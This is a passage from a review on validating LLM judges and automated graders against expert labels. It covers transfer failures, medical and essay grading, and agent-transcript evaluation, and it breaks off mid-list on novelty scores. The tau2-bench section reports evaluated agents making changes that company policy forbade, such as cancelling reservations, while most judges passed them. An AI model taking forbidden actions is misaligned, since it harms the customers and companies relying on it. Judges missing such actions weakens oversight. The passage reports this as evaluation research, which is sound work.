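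Reusing examples makes a grader look better than it is. A model tested on its training examples may have memorised the verdicts. Calibrating on the training examples is a less obvious mistake, but it makes the grader overconfident. If a fine-tuned judge reproduces 99% of the verdicts it trained on and 85% of new ones, a calibrator fitted to the training examples would assign 99% confidence to new verdicts, of which 15% are wrong. The developer would then escalate too few of them.

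Choosing the best of many candidates also inflates measured agreement with experts, even if no model trains on the examples. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, each of which would agree with experts on 80% of cases in the long run, and keeps the one that does best on 100 examples. If the prompts err independently, the winner will typically score about 87% on those examples but only about 80% on new ones. Each round of rubric revision has the same effect, because the developer has already adjusted the rubric to the cases that would have exposed its failures.

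Even unseen examples may be too similar to the training set to test a judge fairly. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers, then tested them on unseen answers, some to questions from the training set and some to new questions. Nearly all the judges did worse on the new questions. A developer who splits the reference set at random, so that answers to the same question are in both the training and test sets, will therefore overestimate how well the judge handles new questions.

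### How many expert labels are enough?

A few expert labels can help a lot when a judge can already do the task and only needs to learn where experts set the boundaries between grades. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a language model writes small programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Adding 16 human labels per topic raised agreement by 0.096 to 0.166 in alpha, and more than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The labels also removed most of the programs' tendency to grade too high. According to the paper, the labelled examples show where the boundaries between grades lie, which written guidelines leave open. The choice of passages to label mattered more than the number of labels. At 16 labels per topic, 50 topics would still need 800 labels.

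A small number of human labels can also be enough when they only have to correct many LLM judgements. *DIAL* (2026) combined the preferences of up to 21 LLM judges with human preferences, using as few as 300, 80 and 60 human labels on three datasets. With the fewest labels, a model fitted to the human preferences alone often had no finite solution. This can happen in a Bradley-Terry model if, for example, one system wins every comparison, because raising that system's score always lowers the loss. The LLM judgements added enough comparisons to avoid this.

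How much a judge adds to a fixed set of expert labels depends on how well the two correlate. For estimating an average, such as a system's mean score, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses the formula

gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where n is the number of expert labels, N the number of outputs that the judge has scored, and ρ the correlation between judge and expert. With ρ² = 0.4, 100 expert labels and 1,000 judged outputs, the gain is 1 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 1.56, so the 100 labels are worth about 156. Simulations in the paper put the lower end of the gain at 1.36. However many outputs the judge scores, the gain at this correlation can never exceed 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67. A cheap judge of this quality makes the experts' labels go further, but it comes nowhere near replacing them. The calculation also concerns the overall average, so it gives no assurance about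 any particular region.

Fine-tuning a model uses the most labels. In JudgeLM, results kept improving as the training set grew from 3,500 to 100,000 judgements. The number of labels needed depends on the method, and all of these figures describe agreement on inputs much like the labelled ones.

### Two transfer tests from 2024

Two studies from 2024 tested graders on inputs unlike those they had learned from. The graders are now old, but the study designs are still useful.

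Developers train the leading machine translation metrics, including COMET, on human ratings collected for WMT, an annual translation competition whose texts often come from the same fields, such as news. The organisers had described these metrics as robust across domains. To test this, Zouhar and colleagues had linguists with medical experience rate 21 systems' translations of biomedical abstracts, collecting about 25,000 judgements across 11 translation directions.

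A metric's correlation with experts cannot be compared directly between two such datasets, because the translations also differ. In the biomedical set, 72% of segments contained no errors, against 45% in the WMT set. The team therefore measured each metric's advantage over simple formulas such as BLEU, which count matching words or characters and are not trained on ratings. The fine-tuned metrics had a large advantage on the WMT data, but it was much smaller on the biomedical data and disappeared for some metrics. Metrics that use a pretrained model but are not trained on ratings did not show this drop. One example is BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of a translation and its reference.

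Further experiments traced the cause to the ratings. Additional pretraining on biomedical text improved BERTScore but not COMET. Training on biomedical ratings did improve COMET, raising its rank correlation with experts from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 judgements and to 0.328 with 6,000, so the first 1,000 helped more than the next 5,000. Even without them, COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical data. The original fine-tuning was therefore worthwhile, but a developer who relied on the WMT results would have overestimated its benefit. The study covers only one new domain, and its comparison assumes that the simple formulas work equally well in both domains.

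Huang and colleagues tested four fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets and compared them with GPT-4. The first two columns below show accuracy in comparing answers, and the last shows correlation with reference scores for single answers.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
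| Prometheus-13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

Prometheus, which was trained only to score single answers, clearly beat GPT-4 at that task. When it had to compare two answers by scoring each, it fell 30 points behind GPT-4. GPT-4 was first or second on every test. But GPT-4 also wrote the reference verdicts for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so only the middle column measures agreement with people.

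The gap widened on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes trick comparisons in which the wrong answer looks more polished. The fine-tuned judges chose correctly in only 17% to 47% of these comparisons, which is worse than guessing, while GPT-4 did so in 64% to 77%. The fine-tuned judges also did not respond properly to new instructions. Rewriting the prompt to ask only about factual errors barely changed Auto-J's accuracy on a set of factual questions, which went from 60% to 58%.

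Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned each judge into a classifier for one task. They used the same data to train a classifier one-twentieth the size of a 7-billion-parameter judge, and it did about as well as the judge on three of the four test sets. This suggests that the larger model's general abilities contributed little to the grading. If so, they would also contribute little on unfamiliar inputs, where they are needed most.

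### Newer graders

Work from 2025 and 2026 finds the same weakness in more recent judges, with an important difference between large and small models. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned judges with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on English, Spanish and Basque examples. They tested them on RECON, a benchmark made in the same way as the training data, and on FLASK, where people had scored the answers. The table shows Pearson correlations with the reference scores before and after fine-tuning. (A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores lie on a straight line when plotted against each other.)

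| Judge | Test set | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | RECON (similar) | 0.526 → 0.841 | 0.501 → 0.723 | 0.460 → 0.735 |
| 8B | FLASK (different) | 0.301 → 0.393 | 0.193 → 0.258 | 0.213 → 0.308 |
| 70B | RECON (similar) | 0.803 → 0.900 | 0.705 → 0.856 | 0.750 → 0.831 |
| 70B | FLASK (different) | 0.594 → 0.440 | 0.476 → 0.350 | 0.424 → 0.336 |

Fine-tuning helped the small judge on both test sets, but the small judge still did worse on FLASK than the large judge did without fine-tuning. In all three languages, fine-tuning made the large judge better on familiar inputs and worse on unfamiliar ones. Other tables in the paper give somewhat different English scores for what appears to be the same large judge (0.831 on RECON after fine-tuning and 0.524 on FLASK before it). Those scores would make both the gain and the drop smaller but wouldn't reverse either.

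With each round of training, the large judge gave more answers the top score of 5, which may partly explain its decline. Its judgements of conciseness and readability improved slightly, while those of logical correctness, factuality and harmlessness got worse. A developer who validated it only on style would have concluded that it was improving. Part of the decline may also come from a change in the scoring standard, because the training scores came from GPT models and the FLASK scores came from people. The judge therefore faced new inputs and a new standard at the same time. Training on the experts' own verdicts might have reduced the decline.

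Judges that other teams built for general use show a similar pattern in the same study. Prometheus 2, a later version of the judge that Huang and colleagues tested, had a correlation of 0.826 on RECON in English, slightly above the 0.812 of an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On FLASK, its correlation was 0.477, below Llama's 0.531 and the 0.684 of GPT-5.2, a general OpenAI model. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) also tested Prometheus 2 and likewise describes most specialised judges as too limited for general use.

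Inputs can also become unfamiliar because AI systems improve. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of maths problems on the first attempt, then tested them on answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%. Every judge was less accurate on the newer models' answers. Difficulty cannot fully explain this, because judges trained on newer answers mostly did worse on older ones. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points and did little harm to accuracy on older answers. The correct verdicts came from answer keys. If experts had to supply them instead, each new generation of models could require another round of expert labelling.

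*Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* (Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026) argues that because models that estimate translation quality depend on scarce expert annotations, they are more vulnerable to a change of domain than translation systems are. It finds that adapting these models with data from the new domain helps substantially.

Using a general model as a judge without fine-tuning it avoids the damage from fine-tuning, but the judge's accuracy still varies by task. In *SLMJury* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model with no training as a judge agreed with the reference verdicts in 89.6% of cases across eight benchmarks. The best judges scored 92% to 97% on maths but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test.

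### The trade-off

Fitting a grader closely to the experts' judgements can improve agreement inside the reference set and weaken it outside. In the studies above, COMET's extra skill mostly failed to carry over to biomedical text, but more training on general ratings did not make it much worse there, whereas the 70-billion-parameter judge lost some of the ability it had started with. The difference probably depends on how capable the model was before fine-tuning, since a stronger model has more ability to lose. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of verdicts may therefore become riskier as general models get stronger, although the evidence comes mainly from one family of models.

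A calibrator poses a milder form of the same risk. Suppose a judge scores short answers one point too high on average, and the reference set contains only short answers. The calibrator learns to subtract a point. If the judge scores long answers correctly, their calibrated scores will be a point too low. If the developer notices the error, they can fix it by refitting the calibrator with some expert verdicts on long answers, since the judge itself is unchanged.

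A random test split cannot show any of these failures, because it contains the same kinds of input as the training examples. A developer can estimate them better by holding back a whole kind of input from training, such as one topic, one language or the newest model's answers, and comparing the grader with an untuned judge on those inputs. The result is a fair guide only to similar changes in input.

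## Where have automated evaluators been found to diverge from experts?

Some of the best evidence on how graders handle new kinds of input comes from studies comparing them with people who work in a particular field. Most of these graders are general LLM judges without fine-tuning, so narrow training cannot explain their failures. Researchers found other causes, including missing local knowledge, gaps in the rubric and information the judge was never given.

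### Local medical knowledge

The most detailed of these comparisons, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), sampled 524 questions that community health workers in Rwanda had written to simulate requests for clinical advice. Each question came with one answer from a Rwandan clinician and up to five from LLMs, for a total of about 3,000 answers. Six general practitioners from a district hospital rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. Two of them rated each answer independently, then discussed any scores more than a point apart. The team dropped 18 cases that the raters could not settle. The parent study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, describes its recruits as senior doctors with at least three years' experience, and four of the six had exactly three.

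Five LLMs from 2025 scored the same answers, using a prompt that contained the full rubric and four graded examples. Williams and colleagues call an LLM equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there is at least a 95% probability that its average score is within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average.

| Judge | Criteria on which it was equivalent (of 11) | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | Some too lenient, some too harsh |
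| MedGemma | 3 | Some too lenient, some too harsh |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Too harsh on 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Too lenient on 8 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Some too lenient, some too harsh |

(The paper's discussion credits GPT-5 with one criterion instead of two.) GPT-5's odds of scoring an answer above any given level were 0.33 times the clinicians' odds, and Gemini's were 5.81 times. If clinicians gave the top score to half of a set of answers, these ratios imply that GPT-5 would give it to about 25% and Gemini to about 85%.

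The equivalence test compares average scores, so a judge can pass on a criterion while scoring many individual answers differently from the clinicians. Agreement on individual answers was low, and the LLM judges agreed with one another much more than with the clinicians. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, averaged 0.22 between an LLM and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two LLMs.

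The judges failed most clearly on demographic bias, a criterion that measures how well an answer avoids bias based on features such as age, gender or ethnicity. They gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw bias in some, so the judges' scores carried almost no information about which answers were biased. The judges did vary their scores on a related criterion, understanding of the local context, so the failure was specific to bias rather than common to everything that requires knowledge of Rwanda.

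Some of the divergence may come from the set-up or from the clinicians. The judges' prompt contained no Rwandan clinical guidelines, and Williams and colleagues think that adding them might narrow the gap. The clinicians also favoured answers written by other clinicians, which had 2.65 times the odds of a higher rating. This preference could be a bias, or those answers could be better because their writers know the local health system. The study has no independent standard of correctness to distinguish these explanations.

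Combining the judges helped only slightly. A weighted average of three judges was equivalent to the clinicians on five criteria, one more than Claude alone. Even that gain is probably overstated, because the team fitted the weights to the same clinician scores it then used for the comparison. A plain average of all five judges, which needed no fitting, was equivalent on one criterion.

The team also had 108 of the 524 cases rated in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. Compared with the English cases, the average gap between judge and clinicians grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, 0.12 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Claude, and shrank by 0.13 for GPT-OSS. Gemini's gap appeared to grow by 0.10, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. GPT-5 became harsher in Kinyarwanda, while MedGemma became more lenient. Developers therefore cannot assume that a less common language will widen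 the gap for every judge or shift all judges' scores in the same direction.

### Why HealthBench's grader looked better

These results are much worse than those from the physician validation of HealthBench's grader. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench's developers found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians agreed with each other. Williams and colleagues add that HealthBench's developers found GPT-4.1 equivalent to people on all 34 criteria they tested.

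Williams and colleagues suggest that the rubrics explain much of the contrast. HealthBench's grader decides whether an answer meets a specific requirement, yes or no, while the Rwandan judges score broad qualities, such as logical reasoning, from 1 to 5. The yes-or-no format may well help, but the specific requirements cannot fully explain the contrast, because the validation covered only HealthBench's shared criteria, not the more specific ones written for single conversations. The standards for agreement also differed, since HealthBench's grader had to match physicians about as well as physicians matched one another, which was not very well, whereas the Rwandan judges had to come close to scores that clinicians had already reconciled.

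Judges can also do well on medical text. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, scored summaries of clinical notes. Its intraclass correlation with human evaluators, a measure of how closely raters' scores match, was 0.818 (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854). The difference in task may matter more than the model. A judge can in principle check a summary against the notes, but much of what makes advice suitable for a Rwandan health worker isn't in the question or the answer.

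### When the rubric belongs to another country

A grader can also apply a criterion correctly and still diverge from local experts, because the criterion is wrong for the country. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations and their criteria for Japan. An LLM drafted the changes, a specialist physician accepted or revised them, and two other physicians reviewed the result. Some changes only replaced a name, such as that of a foreign emergency number, but others altered the logic. For example, one original criterion penalises a wrong statement about the ingredients of a cough syrup. The Japanese product contains different ingredients, so if a translator changed only the product's name, the criterion would penalise a true statement.

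The team then graded 18 LLMs with the adapted rubric and with a plain machine translation of the original. On the criteria that the physicians and their LLM assistant had modified, 17.7% of verdicts differed between the two versions. Repeating the same grading changes 7.3% of verdicts, so the rubric accounts for roughly ten percentage points of the difference. Under the translated version, appropriate Japanese advice went uncredited, and some of it lost points under foreign clinical rules.

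This barely showed in the overall results. The average score shifted by 0.027, and the two rankings of the models had a Kendall's τ of 0.817. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. The 18 models form 153 pairs, so about 14 pairs switched order. A developer who looked only at the ranking would have had little reason to question the translated rubric.

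When two of the physicians independently judged whether LLM answers met the adapted rubric's criteria, they agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts (κ = 0.51).

### Errors the rubric does not mention

Rubrics can also lack the criterion that would catch a mistake. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested for this by planting errors in medical answers. They collected answers from OpenAI's o3 to questions from three benchmarks, including 500 from HealthBench. A second model inserted one error of a chosen type into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a drug that the patient must not take, and left the rest unchanged. The researchers then scored both versions with each benchmark's own rubric and grader.

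Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. They judged in 80.3% of reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. Most of the disagreement came from four types of error, including fabricated evidence and overconfidence, which can mislead a reader without changing the treatment.

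Farrow and colleagues measured detection with a paired version of AUROC, which is the share of pairs in which the original answer scores higher than the corrupted one, plus half the share of ties. A rubric unaffected by the errors would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, the best of the three benchmarks, which means the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than the corrupted version (2 × 0.599 − 1 ≈ 0.20). Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks. HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark built on conversations with clinicians, scored close to 0.5. Its rubrics average about two criteria per question, against 11 in HealthBench, so they are less likely to cover the fact that an error changes.

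Whether a rubric caught an error depended on whether its writer could have foreseen it. Rubrics often covered wrong treatments and advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care. They did poorly on wrong doses and numerical thresholds, because an answer can contain many numbers and a rubric cannot list them all. The original answer beat the version with the error in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types.

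Experts often had no trouble recognising the errors that were missed. Dosage and threshold errors were among the least well detected, although the reviewers agreed unanimously that these could affect care. A developer would not have found them by looking for cases where experts disagree. But planted errors may differ from the ones that models make unprompted, so the study does not show how often real answers contain errors that a rubric misses.

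### How much the grader's own knowledge matters

Farrow and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the rubric's effect from the grader's. They used MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each come with one correct and one false answer, and graded 490 pairs with three models of increasing ability (Qwen3-14B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4.1) and three rubrics of increasing detail.

With a generic rubric, the results depended heavily on which model did the grading. A criterion such as "the answer is factually correct" only helps if the grader knows the facts. Graders differed less as the rubrics became more specific, because a specific criterion states the fact and the grader only has to look for it in the answer. In the most detailed rubrics, 79% of the criteria concerned particular facts. Removing those criteria lowered the paired AUROC on the hardest false answers from 0.792 to 0.662 and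 raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%.

Even the most detailed rubrics did not reliably separate the hardest pairs, although the model that wrote the rubrics had MedHallu's background information for each question. A developer writing a rubric for new questions would rarely have such information.

Replacing the grader makes less difference when the rubric doesn't cover the altered fact. Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs with two models from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and ties remained the most common result. The choice of grader made the most difference on generic criteria, as it had on MedHallu. A stronger grader therefore helps most where the rubric leaves room for judgement.

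Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added a criterion for each type of error, such as "the answer cites invented evidence". On a subset of HealthBench, graders then detected 90.6% of fabricated evidence, 86.4% of needless referrals to urgent care and 61.8% of wrong treatments. These rates are optimistic, since the rubric named exactly the errors that the team had planted. Graders also often flagged real studies as invented, particularly studies published after their training data ended, which they could not have learned about. A developer can identify these inputs in advance by looking for answers that cite recent work.

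The second remedy let the grader look things up. A program split each answer into claims, searched for evidence on each and checked whether the results supported it. The team applied it to 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. The program picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and marked it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors overall. It also marked claims as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may be correct, but a developer who sent every flagged answer to an expert would send more than half of the answers without a planted error.

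These experiments compare strong and weak graders on the same items, but they do not establish that a particular grader errs mainly on the questions it would answer wrongly. Testing that would require asking each grader the questions first, then comparing its answers with its verdicts item by item.

### Very good and very poor work

OpRaise, a project led by the University of Cambridge, compared three LLMs (versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) with lecturers on 761 psychology essays from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. According to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, the LLMs matched the lecturers' marks in 35% to 65% of cases. They tended to give strong essays lower marks and weak essays higher marks than the lecturers did. An essay that a lecturer had marked at 75 usually received a few points less, and one marked at 50 a few points more.

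Errors like these can cancel in the average while doing the most harm at the extremes. Suppose lecturers' marks have an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 8, and a grader's marks have a correlation of ρ = 0.8 with them. If the grader has been tuned to make its squared error as small as possible, it should give marks close to the average whenever it is unsure. Among essays that lecturers mark at y, its average mark is then

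62 + ρ² (y − 62) = 62 + 0.64 (y − 62).

| Lecturer's mark | Grader's average mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 46.6 | +8.6 |
| 50 | 54.3 | +4.3 |
| 62 | 62.0 | 0 |
| 72 | 68.4 | −3.6 |
| 80 | 73.5 | −6.5 |

The grader's overall average is exactly right, but it moves some essays across grade boundaries. British universities usually award a first-class mark from 70 and a pass from 40. The typical essay that experts marked at 72 loses its first, and the typical essay they marked at 38 passes. Alexandru Marcoci, who co-wrote the report, says the LLMs were least accurate near such boundaries, where the decision matters most.

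An off-the-shelf LLM has not been tuned on the lecturers' marks, so this calculation is only one possible explanation. An LLM might also avoid extreme marks because the prompt has no examples of work that deserves them.

Some of the pull towards the middle would appear even between two human markers. Lecturers are inconsistent too, and some of the essays that one of them marks at 72 got a higher mark than they deserved by chance. If a second lecturer's marks have the same average and spread, and a correlation of 0.8 with the first lecturer's, the second lecturer will average 70 on those essays. So 2 points of the grader's 3.6-point shortfall in the example would have arisen with a second lecturer too. A fair test compares the grader with a second human marker on the same essays, or checks whether the grader's marks are less spread out than human markers' are. In the example they are, with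 a standard deviation of 6.4 against the lecturers' 8.

A developer could stretch the grader's marks by dividing each mark's distance from the average by 0.64. The marks at every level would then be right on average, but the random errors would grow too, raising the typical error (root mean square) in the example from 4.8 points to 6.0. The stretched marks would also be too spread out, with a standard deviation of 10. If all the marks are roughly normally distributed, lecturers give a first to about 16% of essays, the original grader to about 11% and the stretched grader to about 21%. Dividing by 0.8 instead would match the lecturers' spread and so give the right number of firsts, while raising the typical error only to 5.1 points. Essays that lecturers mark at 72 would then average 70, as they would with the second lecturer.

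The LLMs' tendency to give middling marks can also make agreement depend on who is being graded. The LLMs matched lecturers in 63% of cases at Cambridge and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. If Cambridge's marks cluster more tightly around the middle, a grader that gives middling marks would match them more often without being any better at judging essays. Different marking criteria at the two universities could also explain the gap.

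Studies differ on whether automated graders get the average right and whether they compress the extremes. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a paper in which AI tools gave higher marks than people on average. The judge in *EuroExec* exaggerated the differences between strong and weak systems, whereas the OpRaise models understated differences in quality. A developer can find out which pattern applies by plotting the grader's marks against the experts' over the full range, which requires a reference set with enough very good and very poor work.

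### Forbidden actions in agent transcripts

An agent is an LLM that uses tools to act, for example by changing a customer's booking. Judging one means reading a long transcript and deciding whether its actions were right. Im (2026) studied this in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, using tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were the agents in 2,160 conversations, many of which included a request that company policy required the agent to refuse.

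The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final state of the database with a stored correct answer. A company with a deployed agent has no such answers, so it would normally have an LLM judge the transcript. Im's main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, the judge passed 929.

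To find out which was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 conversations without seeing any automated verdict, then resolved their disagreements. Neither was a specialist in airline or retail policy. Their independent labels agreed fairly well on whether the agent had handled the task correctly (κ = 0.69), less well on whether it had been right to change the database (κ = 0.48), and poorly on whether it had complied with the policy (κ = 0.31).

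With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations, the judge agreed with the human labels on task correctness in 58.4% of cases. A rule that passed every conversation would have agreed in 56.8%. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of conversations and wrongly failed 1.8%. Human labelers marked about 43% of conversations as failures, and the judge passed roughly nine in ten of those.

In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation the customer was not entitled to cancel. Im tested whether stronger judges would catch these changes, with and without the policy document in the prompt. The table gives the results when each judge saw the full transcript.

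| Evaluator | Agreement on task correctness | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

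The two older models passed almost every conversation, with or without the policy document. GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from 2026, was clearly better without the policy. With the policy it caught every forbidden change, but it also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done nothing wrong. The document made it stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones. Eleven cases are too few for precise rates. If a judge passes six of them, its true pass rate could be between about 23% and 83%.

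Im also tried a rule that uses no model. It passes a conversation if the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, or left it alone when the task did not. The rule matched people's judgements of task correctness in 76.6% of cases and correctly failed all 11 conversations with forbidden changes. The second result is almost automatic, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the benchmark's stored answer did not call for one, which is what the rule checks. The rule also had information that the judges lacked. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which people thought the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong, mostly because the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Even so, a company that can specify which types of request should lead to a change could run this check cheaply alongside a judge.

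No evaluator did well on policy compliance. A rule that labelled every conversation compliant would have agreed with people 68.8% of the time, more often than any of the four evaluators Im ran on the full set. People also found this question the hardest, so unreliable labels may explain part of the shortfall.

Im cites two other studies with similar findings. In Advani (2026), judges identified failed conversations with an AUROC of at most 0.65 on 9,876 transcripts from the same benchmark. In Mohammadi (2026), judges noticed only 45% of the defects in an agent's working when its final answer was correct. But the automatic scoring that comes with benchmarks also makes errors. It wrongly failed 11.2% of conversations in Im's weighted sample, and *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which reviewed 1,302 attempts at web tasks, found that rule-based scoring reported fewer successes than experts did.

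### Information the grader never received

Im's study also used a second automated evaluator, GPT-4.1-mini, whose failure is easier to explain. In some of the conversations, it checked each change before the agent made it. To save space, the program gave it at most the last 20 messages and only the first 800 characters of each. In one conversation, the status of the customer's order began at character 950 of a longer message. The checker rejected a legitimate change five times, repeatedly stating that nothing confirmed the order's status. In another, it rejected valid requests because the messages in which the customer had proved their identity were no longer in its input.

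Im traced only these two cases in detail, so the number of wrong rejections with this cause is unknown. But the conditions for it were common, since 59.4% of tool results in the shop and 27.5% in the airline exceeded 800 characters. A developer could find the cases at risk without expert labels by listing those in which the program had cut text.

The main judge's input was also limited in length, and 57 of the 120 labelled conversations exceeded the limit. The shortened transcripts do not explain why the judge was so lenient, because its agreement with people rose by at most two percentage points when Im reran it on the full transcripts.

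Missing information affects experts too. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians grading HealthBench answers had about 2.5 times the odds of disagreeing with each other when the question left out context or was ambiguously phrased. Uncertainty in the medicine itself did not raise the odds. Supplying the missing context could improve the reference set as well as the grader.

### Safety scores for voice agents

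Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, studied agents that talk to customers by phone. Three trained annotators at the software company Sprinklr scored 242 retail and telecoms conversations, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored them with the same rubric. The table shows average scores on four of the measures, with the first annotator as the human baseline.

| Measure | Telecoms: human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Retail: human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
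|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Safety recall | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Goal reached after a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Efficient use of turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Human annotators and AI judges roughly agreed on efficiency and differed most on safety, particularly in telecoms. All three annotators gave high safety scores in telecoms, so the gap there does not depend on which annotator is chosen. The gap was smaller in retail, where one annotator scored below GPT-4.1 on safety recall in one of the three set-ups.

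The paper suggests that the gap comes from cases where the safe action is to stop. For instance, when a customer's SIM card is locked, the agent should transfer the call to a person. The judges sometimes credited the agent for this and sometimes penalised it for leaving the task unfinished. The rubric did not make clear which was correct, and people relied on their sense of the situation. This is a plausible source of divergence, and a clearer rubric might remove it.

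The figures should be read with caution. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava conclude that people are stricter on safety, but people gave higher safety scores than the judges did. If the judges were penalising agents for safe transfers, they were stricter than the people. Some of the human recall scores are above 1, which is impossible for a share of events, so the annotators or the calculation must not have followed the usual definition of recall. One annotator's retail scores are identical in all three set-ups. Because the study compares averages over whole sets of conversations, its results can't be used to work out how often a judge and a person disagreed about the same call.

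### Patterns across the studies

The best-supported pattern is that one grader can agree well with people on some criteria and badly on others, even when judging the same outputs. This happened in the Rwandan study, the voice-agent study, and with the fine-tuned judge that became better on style and worse on logic. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava also cite a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions.

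Missing information is also a recurring problem across very different fields. The judges in the reverse-engineering study lacked the source code, HealthBench's rubrics often lacked the fact an error had altered, and Im's checker lacked part of the conversation. In each case, people with the information could often settle the question.

Several results suggest that automated graders can make serious errors even where experts agree. The clinicians agreed about dosage errors that the rubrics missed. In the voice-agent study, people and automated judges differed most on safety, while the annotators disagreed with one another most on other measures. Policy compliance in tau2-bench is an exception, since both people and automated judges found it difficult.

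Automated evaluators don't all err in the same direction. GPT-5 was harsher than the Rwandan clinicians, and Gemini was more lenient. On tau2-bench, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly passed about as many conversations as it wrongly failed until Im added the policy document, after which it marked most of the correct conversations as failures. A correction fitted to one judge and prompt may therefore make the results from another judge or prompt less accurate.

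Other findings rest on a single study. Only the Rwandan team, which used clinicians from one hospital, found that judges missed demographic bias. The evidence that a policy document makes a strong judge reject good work comes from one model and 55 correct conversations. The tendency of judges to give middle marks has a plausible statistical explanation, but the evidence for it here comes from one project on essays in one subject.

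## Can distance from the judged examples flag unreliable cases?

The failures described so far were found by comparing the grader's verdicts with human verdicts on the same outputs. A developer who applies a grader to new inputs has no human verdicts for them, and needs another way to spot unreliable cases. One option is a novelty score, which measures how much an input differs from the reference set. Since the developer has checked the grader only on inputs like those in the reference set, it seems reasonable to trust its verdicts less as the score rises.

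The methods come mostly from research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. Researchers in that field usually report an AUROC for separating new inputs from familiar ones. Simulations by Guérin and colleagues showed that even perfect separation leaves some errors undetected.

### Distance to the nearest judged examples

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, measure how far an input lies from its k-th closest training example. Applied to a grader, the method has four steps:

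1. Turn every example in the reference set into an embedding, and scale each embedding to length 1.
2. Do the same for the new input, which gives the embedding z.
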